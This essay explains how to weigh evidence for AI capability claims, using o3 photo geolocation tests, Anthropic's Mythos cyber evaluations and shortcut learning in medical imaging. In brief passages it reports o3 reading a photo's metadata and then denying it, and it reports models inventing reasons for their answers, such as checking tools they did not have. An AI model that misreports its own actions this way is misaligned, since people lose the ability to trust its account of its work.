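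A critic can misuse the same rule by adding details to someone else's claim. *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence* accuses AI optimists of picturing one disaster, perhaps from a film, and finding it improbable, when many different disasters are possible. This complaint is fair, because if something could happen in ten independent ways, each with a 5% chance, the chance of it happening would be about 40%. But the post's own argument needs all five of its premises to be true. If they were independent and each 80% likely, the chance of that would be only about 33%.

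Adding details to a vague claim makes it less likely to be true. If one person gives "AI can read soil" a 70% probability and another gives a fully detailed version of the claim 8%, they may not disagree.

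## Weighing anecdotes, announcements and controlled tests

When weighing a screenshot of o3 naming the beach in Kelsey Piper's photo, it is more useful to ask how likely such a screenshot would be if o3 couldn't locate photos at all than to ask how impressive the result is. That probability is the denominator of the likelihood ratio, and it is often surprisingly high.

The table ranks six kinds of evidence, starting with the kind that turns up most easily when a claim is false.

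| Evidence | How it could turn up if the claim were false |
|---|---|
| A striking screenshot | Someone posted the best of many tries, or the answer leaked |
| A company's announcement | The company chose the tests, the settings and the comparisons |
| A benchmark score | The model saw the questions in training, or the test covers less than the claim does |
| An outsider's test with safeguards | The tester overlooked a leak, or got lucky on a few cases |
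| A comparison with a control | Chance, or some other difference between the two groups |
| A machine-checked proof | The formal statement differs from the claim people care about |

This ranking is rough. For example, a benchmark with 1,000 private questions is better evidence than an outsider's test on five photos. The last kind of evidence, a machine-checked proof, is available only for mathematical claims. OpenAI could release a Lean proof with its October 2026 refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but a model's ability to recognise beaches can't be proved in Lean.

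### Selective reporting

Suppose a model with no skill would name the exact spot where a photo was taken for one photo in 200, by luck, and a skilled model would do so for half of them. If you pick a photo, try it once and the model is right, the likelihood ratio is 50% to 0.5%, or 100 to 1 in favor of skill.

Now suppose 1,000 people try one photo each, and you see only the best result. The unskilled model would produce at least one hit with probability 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%, and the skilled model almost certainly would too. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.007, so the same screenshot is almost no evidence that the model is skilled.

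People naturally share an AI system's hits and forget its misses, so a screenshot can mislead even if nobody lied. To judge one, you need to know how many people tried and what results the others got.

Companies can select too, since they decide which tests to run and which results to put in the headline. Their interest in looking good also makes a favourable report more likely when the claim is false, which lowers the ratio.

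### The Claude Mythos announcement

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected partners because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Admirers singled out a test in which Mythos was given known bugs in the Firefox browser and wrote a fully working attack in 72% of trials. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 did so in under 1%.

Critics complained that commentators were treating advertising as fact, and the details of the Firefox test support them. Anthropic ran the test on the browser's JavaScript engine without the usual defences, including the sandbox, which keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer. Nearly every successful run also relied on the same two bugs, which Firefox's developers had already fixed. When Anthropic removed those bugs, the rate of full success fell to 4.4%.

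The 72% is therefore weak evidence that Mythos could break into an up-to-date browser. It is much better evidence that Mythos can pick the most useful bugs from a long list and turn them into an attack, because the model kept settling on the same two bugs from different starting points.

One reply to the critics is that they knew about these weaknesses because Anthropic had published them, and companies don't usually advertise by describing the faults in their own tests. Companies don't usually advertise by warning that their product is dangerous either, but this point is weaker, because a warning that a product is dangerously powerful can also attract investors. Another reply is that the critics were less strict with pessimistic claims, even though confident arguments that language models have fundamental limits have a poor record too.

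Outside evidence is a stronger reply. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was a step up from earlier models. According to AppSec Adventures' summary of that evaluation (2026), Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, a task that would take a person about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Simulations like this lack many of the defences of real networks.

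Mozilla, which makes Firefox, announced that it had used Mythos to find 271 security bugs, all of which it fixed in a single release. Expert Insights' *Claude Mythos Finds 271 New Firefox Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that some people remained sceptical because the official advisory credited Claude with only three entries. Mozilla's explanation, in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, is that the advisory groups bugs found by Mozilla's own staff under a few headings, and that the three credited entries came from an earlier batch. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, but says a high rating doesn't mean anyone has a working attack.

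Mozilla could hardly have invented the bugs, since over 100 people contributed code to the effort. But the number of bugs is weaker evidence of how much better Mythos was than other models. Mozilla had also improved the software that directs the models, and Opus 4.6 had already found many bugs with it. A fair comparison would have run both models on the same code with the same software.

A newer version of Mythos has since completed all of AISI's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The critics were right about the 72%, but anyone who took it to mean Mythos was mostly hype was wrong.

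### Piper's beach and the suspicions of cheating

Piper gave o3 her photo with no further questions, and it answered Marina State Beach. Its explanation mentioned tan sand, a kite and a grey winter sky, which would fit many beaches.

Commenters suspected that o3 had found the answer some other way, such as from coordinates in the photo's metadata. ChatGPT can also draw on earlier conversations, and a website can estimate its visitors' locations from their IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. With any of these clues, o3 might have named the right beach without being able to recognise it.

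The programmer Simon Willison found that the suspicions were partly right in *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining* (2025). He had to switch off ChatGPT's memory to stop o3 from using his earlier chats. He then gave it a photo of an ordinary house and some hills in El Granada, California. o3 first guessed Cambria, about 200 miles away, and gave El Granada as its second guess.

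Willison argued that o3 couldn't have read the photo's coordinates, because then its first guess would have been the right town. That seems reasonable, but he later discovered that o3 had access to his rough location, which might explain its second guess. A reader of the forum Hacker News also reported that o3 had once read a photo's metadata and lied about it.

Willison therefore tried photos from rural Madagascar and urban Buenos Aires, thousands of miles from his home, after removing the metadata. o3 gave convincing answers for both.

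### Alexander's six pictures

The blogger Scott Alexander ran a more careful test in *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*. He took the first picture from Google Street View and the rest from old personal photos that weren't online. He removed the metadata by taking screenshots and saving them again in a paint program, and he flipped each picture left to right to make it harder to match with Street View. All but one came from more than 1,000 miles away. He used a long prompt Piper had written, because she said it helped a lot.

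| Picture | Real location | o3's first guess |
|---|---|---|
| A featureless plain | Texas–New Mexico border | The right region, at a point 110 miles away |
| A flag among rocks | Near Gorak Shep, Nepal | Just north-east of Gorak Shep, give or take 8 km |
| A college dorm room | Rohnert Park, California | Columbus, Ohio |
| A close-up of a lawn | Westland, Michigan | The Pacific Northwest |
| A close-up of a brown river | The Mekong in northern Thailand | The Ganges in India |
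| The house with that lawn | Westland, Michigan | Richfield, Minnesota |

The Mekong was o3's fourth guess for the river. When Alexander added that the photo was taken in 2008, o3 moved the Mekong to first place but chose a stretch near Phnom Penh, about 1,100 km from the right one.

Two good answers out of six would be unlikely without some ability, since the region o3 named for the plain, the Llano Estacado, covers only about 1/1,900 of the world's land. Alexander also published o3's misses, so we know he didn't pick the two best results from a long series.

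The Nepal picture caused the most argument. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*, one reader pointed out that anyone asked where people plant flags among high, bare rocks would think of Mount Everest, and Gorak Shep is on the trail to its base camp. Alexander responded by giving o3 close-ups from two other mountains. It recognised Mount Fuji but mistook Mount Olympus in Greece for a trail in the American Midwest. When given the full photo of Olympus, it identified the mountain on its third guess.

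Other readers had mixed results. One tried ten photos, and o3 came within 3 km on four of them, sometimes after a request to be more specific. It missed two by 200 to 300 km and the other four by 760 km or more, including a scene in central Illinois that it placed in Japan. Another reader found that it often failed to locate streets in Siberia unless the photos showed Russian writing or a flag. It also mistook a mountain landscape in Kyrgyzstan for Colorado.

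The reader with the ten photos noticed that o3 did best with places that tourists often photograph. Alexander found this the most useful rule of thumb, since Piper's beach and his own trail in Nepal are popular with tourists, while his old house in Michigan isn't. The tests therefore support "o3 can locate many tourist photos" much better than "o3 can locate any photo".

### Patterson's match

Sam Patterson is a strong player of GeoGuessr, a game about locating Street View scenes. He narrowly lost a five-round game to o3. Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player* quotes his report that o3 named all five countries and twice came within a few hundred metres. Patterson was closer in three rounds, as Willison notes in *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, but o3 gained more points from the two it won.

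Patterson also put false coordinates into the files. Someone who can read landscapes and someone who reads metadata will both do well on ordinary photos, but false coordinates should mislead only the one who reads metadata. In one file, the coordinates placed a scene from the Andean coffee region in suburban Bangkok, and o3 dismissed them as obviously wrong.

False coordinates only 100 miles from the real place would have been a harder test, because the contradiction would have been less obvious and o3 might have relied on them. The check shows that o3 didn't need metadata to locate these scenes, but not that it would ignore metadata whenever it was available.

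o3 could also search the web, which GeoGuessr's rules forbid. In an Austrian scene it read a taxi firm's web address off a car and looked up the town. Patterson later repeated the two rounds in which o3 had used search, this time without it, and the guesses were nearly the same.

Alexander doubted that the close score meant o3 was only as good as a strong human player. He could often get within 50 miles himself on Patterson's scenes, about half of which had visible place names, so small differences in score might be luck. He also pointed out that Patterson hadn't used Piper's prompt.

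### Testing the famous prompt

Piper built her prompt by asking o3, after each mistake, how it could have avoided the error, then adding the answer to her instructions. People who tried the prompt saw o3 work out where their photos were taken, and many were impressed by the prompt.

But o3 could already locate photos when people simply asked where they were taken. Good results with the prompt were therefore almost as likely if the prompt did nothing as if it helped. They were decent evidence of o3's ability, but almost no evidence that the prompt improved it. To find out whether it did, someone had to run the same photos without the prompt.

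In 2026, Goedecke did this with 200 images from three public collections for *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work*. It took about six hours and $15.

| Model and prompt | Median error | Within 25 km | Within 100 km | Within 500 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, plain prompt | 83 km | 58 | 109 | 176 |
| o3, Piper's prompt | 102 km | 59 | 99 | 172 |
| GPT-5.4, plain prompt | 163 km | 26 | 74 | 148 |
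| GPT-5.5, plain prompt | 157 km | 39 | 77 | 161 |

With the plain prompt, o3 located ten more images to within 100 km than it did with Piper's prompt, a difference of five percentage points. If we treat the two runs as independent samples, the standard error of that difference is also about five points. The gap could therefore easily be chance, and the test doesn't show that Piper's prompt made o3 worse.

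It does make a large benefit unlikely. If we allow two standard errors for chance, the prompt might have raised the share of images within 100 km by at most about five points, and the share within 25 km by at most about ten. Both runs used the same images, so comparing the results image by image could have given tighter limits.

The images were public, so o3 may have been trained on some of them along with their locations. Goedecke replies that a model that had memorized the answers would have done better, and that the comparison between prompts is still useful. This seems mostly right, although the prompt couldn't have helped much on any image o3 had memorized. Piper's prompt also tells the model to stop and ask the user before searching the web. Goedecke doesn't mention that step, so the test may have left out part of what the prompt was meant to do.

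Even with these limits, the result weakens one of Alexander's objections to Patterson's match, since the missing prompt probably made little difference. It also confirms that the ability was real, because o3 placed more than half of the images within 100 km with only a one-line request.

### Newer models and human experts

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 did worse than o3 on Goedecke's images. They placed 74 and 77 images within 100 km, compared with 109 for o3. Both gaps are more than three standard errors, which is too large to attribute to chance.

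The investigative group Bellingcat had found a similar decline earlier, using its own holiday photos. Its first test, in June 2025, included Google Lens, an image search tool, as a control. The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025) notes that a few ChatGPT models narrowly beat Google Lens, so the ability looked less startling than it had in the screenshots.

Bellingcat repeated the test two months later, leaving out five photos it had published in the meantime. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports that GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high, the earlier winner and a smaller relative of o3. Google's AI Mode did best and was the only system to recognise the Dutch seaside town of Noordwijk. GPT-5's more expensive versions placed that photo in France.

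The claim that "AI can locate photos" can therefore become less true of one company's products while becoming more true of another's. In 2025, The Algorithmic Bridge summed up the excitement as the discovery that o3 was, or soon would be, the best GeoGuessr player in the world. In November 2026, *GeoGuesser Bench*, by Mao, Wang and colleagues, reported that the best of 23 newer models still trailed top players.

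The test used 42 rounds from the finals of the 2023 and 2024 GeoGuessr World Cups. The models could turn, zoom and move through the scenes, but they worked offline, so they couldn't look up the answers. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 4,352 points out of 5,000, while the better of the two human finalists in each round averaged 4,770. Those scores correspond to errors of about 207 km and 70 km.

The comparison is slightly unfair to both sides. The players had only a minute per round, but they could place their guesses on a map, and taking the better of two guesses each time makes them look more accurate than they were.

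The models might also have seen these rounds in training, because the finals were broadcast. Mao and colleagues therefore added 80 locations of their own. Of the 23 models, 19 scored higher on those, so there was no sign that having seen the broadcast rounds had helped.

GPT-5.2 averaged only 1,243 points on this test's 80 new locations because it often replied that it didn't know, which scored zero. When it did answer, it averaged 4,324, slightly more than GPT-5.4, which answered every time. GPT-5.2 may have answered only for the easier locations, but its overall score clearly understates its geographic ability.

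### Asking the model how it knew

People often ask a model to explain a surprising answer, and a detailed explanation can be very convincing. Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations in *GeoRC*. They had three expert GeoGuessr players, including the reigning world champion, write down the clues behind their guesses for 500 scenes, then scored the models' explanations from 0 to 100 on how well they matched the experts'.

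Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country 91% of the time, about as often as the weakest of the three experts. But its explanations scored only 43, while the experts' explanations averaged 57 when compared with one another. As a baseline, the researchers had a language model invent an explanation for each photo, knowing where it came from but without seeing it. Those explanations scored 18. Some small models that saw the photos scored only a few points more, even though they got the country right about 60% of the time.

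A low score doesn't prove that an explanation is false, since a scene may contain several good clues and even experts choose different ones. But many explanations contained plain errors. Gemini identified a roadside post as the standard German design, but the photo came from Czechia. Several models mentioned checking Google Maps or Google Earth, although they had no tools.

James Hays, one of the researchers, suggests in an article from Georgia Tech that the models recognise a place first and then look for evidence to support their answer, some of which they make up. If so, a model would give a fluent explanation whether it had recognised the landscape, remembered the photo or read the metadata, so the explanation's likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

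A bad explanation is also weak evidence against an AI system's ability. Commenters distrusted o3 partly because it explained its guess about the beach so poorly, but human experts can't always explain their guesses either. Trevor Rainbolt, a famous GeoGuessr player, said he could "never explain" one of his remarkable guesses.

Records of what a model did are more useful than its account of why. When o3 read a photo's metadata and then denied doing so, the log of its work showed the software it had used. A model's explanation can also include details that people can check for themselves, such as a taxi firm's web address.

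Piper's method of improving her prompt had a related weakness, because she relied on o3 to diagnose its own mistakes. Goedecke warns that models readily make up explanations of their own reasoning and will almost always agree that a change to the prompt helped.

### Combining the evidence

Suppose that in April 2025 someone put the odds at 1 to 50 that o3 can locate ordinary outdoor photos from the image alone far better than an untrained person can. The ratios below are invented, but they show how quickly good evidence can overcome a low prior.

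| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 50 | 2% |
| A striking screenshot | 3 | 3 to 50 | 6% |
| A small test with safeguards | 10 | 30 to 50 | 38% |
| A large test that counts every miss | 100 | 3,000 to 50 | 98% |

Someone who stayed doubtful after the screenshot and was nearly certain after the large test would have been right both times.

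Multiplying the ratios works only if each piece of evidence adds something new. If ten news articles about Piper's beach all rest on one screenshot, the probability should still be 6%. A reader who multiplies by 3 for each article would instead get a combined ratio of 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and a probability of 99.9%.

Separate tests can also share a flaw. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that o3 can see the user's location and would use it to correctly place every photo taken near home. Then even if o3 can't read landscapes, there is at least a 10% chance that all such tests succeed, so the combined likelihood ratio can't exceed 10, however many people try it. That limit doesn't apply to Willison's photo from Madagascar, because knowing that he lives in California wouldn't help o3 place it.

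## Ruling out shortcuts and leaked answers

A one-in-ten chance of a shared flaw, such as o3 seeing the user's location, limits the likelihood ratio to 10. If the result passes a check that would expose four out of five such flaws, the chance of an undetected flaw falls to 2%, and the limit rises to 50.

Often the flaw is a **shortcut**, a pattern in the test data that lets a system get the right answer without the claimed ability. It can also be **leakage**, where the system gets the answer by a route the testers meant to block, such as the coordinates in a photo's metadata.

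Medical images are useful for learning to check for shortcuts and leaked answers, because models appear to detect things in them that doctors can't. Some of these apparent abilities turned out to be real and others didn't, though the first results looked similar. Most of the studies date from 2020 to 2024 and used image classifiers, networks that learn a single task from labelled examples. Today's systems are far more capable, but they can also use shortcuts.

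### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained one simple image classifier to predict from a knee X-ray whether the patient avoided refried beans, and another to predict whether the patient avoided beer. Both tasks should be impossible, but the AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer, where 0.5 is guessing. The team had over 25,000 X-rays, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, so luck can't easily explain these results.

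Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* names differences between X-ray machines and markers of the clinic as two of the clues. These can reveal something about diet because diets vary from place to place.

Suppose two clinics each X-ray 100 patients, and 20 patients at the first clinic avoid beans, compared with 40 at the second. A model that can detect only which clinic took the X-ray will rate everyone at the second as more likely to avoid beans. Of the 60 people who avoid beans, 67% went to the second clinic, as did 43% of the other 140. When a clue has only two values, the AUC is 0.5 plus half the difference between those shares, or 0.62. This is almost exactly the real score for beans, even though the model in this example uses no information about knees.

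Removing the clue barely helped. When the researchers kept a model from using one clue, it learned another that it had previously ignored. The models could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. Hill and colleagues conclude that these features can't simply be removed or adjusted before training.

Heatmaps don't solve the problem either. A heatmap colours the parts of an image that most affected a model's answer, and doctors often use one to judge whether the model relied on sensible parts. But colour over the kneecap can make a prediction seem to have a medical basis when it has none. The bean model also came with heatmaps, which *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* calls spurious.

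The bean and beer models are a useful control for other claims. If a model can predict something absurd from a dataset with an AUC of 0.7, then the same AUC for something plausible is weak evidence that the body contains the relevant information.

A more recent claim falls in this range. In *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) trained models to distinguish patients with public insurance from those with private insurance. The models reached an AUC of about 0.70 on X-rays from a Boston hospital and 0.68 on X-rays from Stanford. The study used only X-rays labelled as normal, from patients under 65, since older Americans get public insurance automatically.

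In the paper's first version, Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2025) checked whether the models were just inferring age, race and sex. The best prediction from those three facts alone had an AUC of 0.59, while a model trained and tested only on white patients reached 0.67. When they blacked out all but one ninth of each image, the AUC stayed between 0.61 and 0.65, whichever ninth they kept. This suggests that the clue is spread across the whole image, as the effects of a machine's settings might be.

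The checks make demographic shortcuts less likely, but they don't rule out equipment or clinics as explanations, and the researchers suspect both. The researchers also tested each hospital's models only on that hospital's patients, so a model could have relied on local habits.

Whether this counts as a shortcut depends on the claim. If the claim is that poverty causes physical changes in the chest, recognising the scanner is a shortcut. But a patient who wants to keep their insurance type private loses that privacy even if the model infers it only from the scanner.

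### Sex from the retina

In 2018 Poplin and colleagues reported that a model could predict a person's sex from a photo of the retina, the back of the eye, with an AUC of 0.97. Eye doctors did not know how to do this.

Two years later, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) noted in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the result and that Poplin's team hadn't shared the model. Colleagues had suggested various explanations, including, whimsically, that the model was detecting traces of mascara.

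Dieck's team then trained their own model, which was right 82.9% of the time. They also ran an online quiz that taught people to look at the angles between blood vessels. The 210 people who finished it averaged 54%, and the best scored around 70%.

Most women have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches one of them off, which might leave a pattern in the retina that the model could use. The team tested this explanation on photos from women with Turner syndrome, who have only one X chromosome. A model that relied on the pattern should classify their photos as male, but the team's model classified 33 of 36 as female, which makes the explanation unlikely.

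Other replications reported similar results. In *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors*, Gerrits, Elen and colleagues (2020) reported an AUC of 0.97 in Qatar. In *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning*, Betzler, Yang and colleagues (2021) reported 0.94 in Singapore, using photos from one type of camera. But each team tested its model only on people from the study that supplied the training data, so the model might have relied on something peculiar to that study.

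**External validation**, testing a model on data from a different source than its training data, is a better check. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) trained a model on photos from UK Biobank, a large health study, and obtained an AUC of 0.93. The model's accuracy fell from 86.5% on UK Biobank photos to 78.6% on 252 photos taken with a different camera at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London.

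A drop like that can mean that a model has lost a shortcut, but eye disease was another explanation here. Moorfields treats people with eye disease, and 108 of the photos showed damage at or near the fovea, the part of the retina that gives the sharpest vision. The model was right on 69.4% of those photos and 85.4% of the other 144, nearly as often as on the original data. With so few photos, the 85.4% figure could be off by about six percentage points either way, and the researchers couldn't rule out that some people were in both datasets.

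Betzler and colleagues' model also did worse when the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, was outside the picture, with an AUC of only 0.69. Mascara can't easily explain this, or the errors on damaged eyes, because make-up doesn't affect the optic disc or the fovea.

AI models have therefore been shown to predict sex from retinal images, though nobody has fully explained how. *Deep Learning Algorithms for Screening and Diagnosis of Systemic Diseases*, a review, lists AUCs from 0.85 to 0.97 across many studies. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, published in March 2026, still calls the specific features elusive.

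A model with a real ability may still get part of its score from clues specific to its dataset. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) found that one model associated clearly visible blood vessels behind the retina with men, the opposite of what earlier research suggested. A panel of experts suspected a quirk of the dataset, such as more short-sightedness in one sex.

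### Testosterone from the retina

Gerrits and colleagues also trained a model to estimate testosterone from retinal photos. Its estimates accounted for 54% of the variation in testosterone between people (*R*² = 0.54). This looked like a new way to measure the hormone without a blood test.

Men have much more testosterone than women, though, so a model can do well by recognising sex, without detecting testosterone. Suppose a group is half men, who average 16 units, and half women, who average 2, with a standard deviation of 5 within each sex. Each average is 7 units from the overall mean, so the variance between the sexes is 7², or 49, and the variance within them is 5², or 25. A model that predicts the average for each person's sex gets an *R*² of 49/(49 + 25), or 66%, even though it can't tell which of two men has more testosterone.

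To test this explanation, the researchers trained separate models on women and men. These models had fewer photos to learn from, which would lower their scores anyway, so the researchers also trained a model on a random half of the data. The table gives the *R*² for three of the traits they studied.

| Training data | Testosterone | Systolic blood pressure | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
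| A random half | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.86 |
| Women only | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Men only | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.86 |

When the data were limited to one sex, the model could barely estimate testosterone. The smaller dataset doesn't explain this, because using a random half of the data reduced accuracy very little. A simple formula using only age and sex also predicted testosterone better than the model did from photos. The model had apparently learned to recognise patients' sex, which the clinic already knew.

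The same checks support the other two claims. Age prediction hardly changed, and blood pressure remained partly predictable within each sex. The photos also predicted blood pressure better than the formula did. So it would have been a mistake to dismiss the team's other predictions because the testosterone prediction failed.

### Race from X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race, a task radiologists had thought almost impossible. On X-rays from outside the training dataset, the AUC ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, far above the scores for predicting whether patients consumed beans or beer.

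The researchers first tried to predict race using only other traits that might differ between the groups. Body-mass index gave an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses gave 0.61 at best. A model that combined age, sex, disease and build reached about 0.65, while the image models exceeded 0.95.

They then degraded the images. The models still worked well after a filter removed so much that people could no longer make out any anatomy. Removing the information about bone density made little difference, and the models usually did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole. Even at a resolution of 4 by 4 pixels, they did better than guessing.

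This result should raise suspicion, even though it also seems to show that the ability is robust. Sixteen grey squares can't show the shape of a rib, so at least part of the signal must be very coarse, such as the overall pattern of brightness. That pattern depends on the patient's body, but it can also depend on how the X-ray was taken and processed.

The team also checked for this by training models on images from a single type of machine and from a single hospital. The models could still predict race, so the researchers concluded that the models didn't rely on local differences in how hospitals take images. They added that two of the hospital datasets used the same procedures for everyone, "presumably independently of race".

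Later work casts doubt on that presumption. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Lotter, which found that technical settings such as the view position (for example, whether the beam passes through the chest from the front or the back) contribute substantially to race recognition. It also cites *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (Burns, Zaiman and colleagues, 2023), which showed that a model could recognise race from the number of pixels in each shade of grey, with no information about shapes.

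External validation may not expose a clue like view position. If hospitals in Boston, Atlanta and California all X-ray one group of patients in bed more often than another group, the clue works at all three. Using images from only one machine may not remove the clue either, if that machine takes both views.

But view position can't explain everything. By the formula from the bean example, a clue with two values gives an AUC of 0.95 only if its share differs between the two groups by 90 percentage points. Nearly all the patients of one race would have to be X-rayed from the front, and nearly all the others from the back. Several weaker clues together could explain more than view position alone, so we still don't know how much of the model's performance comes from the body.

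*Not So Black and White* (Bachina, Garin and colleagues, 2023), a conference abstract, argues that models may recognise race mainly through other traits. The researchers built test sets in which race was increasingly tied to sex or age. In the most skewed sets, the AUC for race fell from about 0.93 to 0.87 when race was tied to sex, and to 0.85 when it was tied to age. (The abstract also says that the AUC fell by 0.07 or 0.08 for every 10% of skew, which can't be right, because the total drop was no larger than that.) These results seem to count against this argument, because a model that relied mainly on sex should have had an AUC below 0.5 on a test set where sex was a completely misleading clue.

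Gichoya and colleagues mention another result that is harder to reconcile, from a study of 1,296 patients' X-rays in which the AUC for race was only 0.66, with a margin of error from 0.54 to 0.79. They suspect that the way the other team reused a model from different datasets hurt its performance, but they couldn't check without access to the data.

The evidence strongly supports the claim that a model can predict self-reported race from X-ray files, including files from other American hospitals. It gives much weaker support to the claim that the model detects race in the anatomy.

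### Having a clue and using it

People worried about the race result because a diagnostic model might use race as a shortcut and make worse decisions for some patients, but a model can contain information about race without using it to make a diagnosis.

To test for shortcuts in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) trained many versions of a diagnostic model, varying how much each one learned about age or race. If a version that learned less about age also treated age groups more equally, the original was probably using age as a shortcut.

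The original acne model encoded a lot of information about patients' ages and missed more cases in older people. But varying the amount of age information had no clear effect on this unfairness, so it must have had a cause other than an age shortcut. For enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, race was a shortcut, and some versions of the model were fairer without being less accurate.

Sutariya and Petersen tried to remove clues about race from the images. They trained models to diagnose disease, then measured how well race could be predicted from what the models had learned. On data from another hospital, the AUC for race was 0.62. Cropping the images to a box around the lungs lowered it to 0.59 and hardly affected diagnosis. Blacking out everything outside the lungs lowered it to 0.57, but the AUC for diagnosis fell from 0.74 to 0.70. Cropping therefore seems worth trying, although it removes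 only some of the information about race.

### When a simple model does too well

Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2023) argue in *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* that a problem people have failed to solve despite decades of engineering probably doesn't have a trivial solution. They call this expectation the **too-good-to-be-true prior**. It gives another warning sign: if a very simple model solves such a problem, the data probably contain a shortcut.

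They tested it on handwritten digits, colouring each kind of digit differently so that a model could read the colour instead of the shape.

| Model | Trained and tested on plain digits | Trained and tested on coloured digits | Trained on coloured digits, tested on plain ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very simple | 90.8% | 97.0% | 61.7% |
| Large | 99.6% | 99.9% | 38.4% |

On coloured digits, the simple model scored within three percentage points of the large one, a warning that both might be using a shortcut. Both then did badly on plain digits, and the large model did worse, so its extra capacity hadn't kept it from relying on the shortcut.

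The simple model can also help train a better large model. Each training image gets a weight equal to the probability that the simple model gets it wrong, so the large model learns mostly from images where the shortcut doesn't work. In tests with planted shortcuts, this made the large models more reliable when the shortcut was misleading, but slightly worse when it wasn't.

The prior can mislead in several ways, one of which appears in the first column of the table. The simple model classified 90.8% of the plain digits correctly, with no planted shortcut, because recognising digits is fairly easy. A high score from a simple model is suspicious only if there was good reason to think the task was hard.

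A problem that is hard for people can still have a simple solution. People do barely better than chance when they try to tell a person's sex from a retina, but Yamashita and colleagues got an AUC of 0.78 with a standard statistical formula and a handful of measurements, such as the angles of blood vessels. Those are real features of the eye that nobody had thought to combine. Newton's law of gravity is also a very simple answer to a problem that people had struggled with for centuries.

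A simple model can also miss shortcuts. If the clue is a faint combination of a scanner's noise, contrast and framing, perhaps only a large model can find it. And as Dagaev and colleagues admit, nobody can know in advance whether a shortcut will help or mislead. A model that relies on green grass to recognize horses can do well in Spain and then fail in snowy Siberia.

### Leaked answers in published research

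Unlike a shortcut, which is usually a feature of the data, leakage usually comes from a mistake in setting up the test, and a common one is putting the same people in the training and test data. If a model trains on a photo of someone's left eye and the test includes their right eye, it may recognise the person instead of the trait. Korot's team avoided this by keeping all of each person's photos in the same set.

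Even partial overlap can inflate a score considerably. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on new people, but 30% of the test cases are people whose answers it has memorized. Its score will be 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 60%, or 72%.

Duplicated cases have the same effect. *Critical Analysis of Data Leakage in WiFi CSI-Based Human Action Recognition* lists other causes of leakage, including having no separate test set and choosing the model's features with the test data. In a forecast, training data from after the event can give away the answer.

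These mistakes don't cause error messages. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) suggests watching for unusually high accuracy, a suspiciously smooth learning curve, and a model that never confuses similar categories. A good model could also show all of these signs, so they justify checking the data but not rejecting the result.

Leakage is common in published work. The peer-reviewed survey *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) found that it affected 294 papers in 17 fields. By May 2024, the running list in Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields.

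Neither number is a base rate, because the survey counts papers with errors and doesn't estimate how many have none. In many of the reviews it draws on, most of the papers examined had errors, but reviewers may choose fields that already look doubtful. Someone setting a prior for a new result should therefore treat leakage as a real possibility without assuming that it is more likely than not.

Correcting leakage can erase an apparent advance. Researchers believed that complex models predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. When Kapoor and Narayanan fixed the leakage, the complex models did not do meaningfully better.

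Publication in a leading journal offers only limited protection against leakage. According to AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* was cited over 600 times before anyone found leakage in it.

### The checks

We can also use these checks on new claims, such as the claim that a model will name the English county where a photo of bare soil was taken. Suppose a model gets 60% of the counties right.

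| Check | What to do with the soil photos | How the check can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Predict from suspected confounders alone | Train a model on the camera type, date and file size, without the picture | It covers only the clues that someone thought of |
| Test on outside data | Use photos by people who took none of the training photos | The new photographers may have the same habits |
| Degrade the input | Hide the soil and keep the edges of the picture, then do the reverse | A model may fail because altered pictures are unfamiliar |
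| Hold the equipment constant | Send one person with one camera to every county, in random order | The light and weather can still differ |
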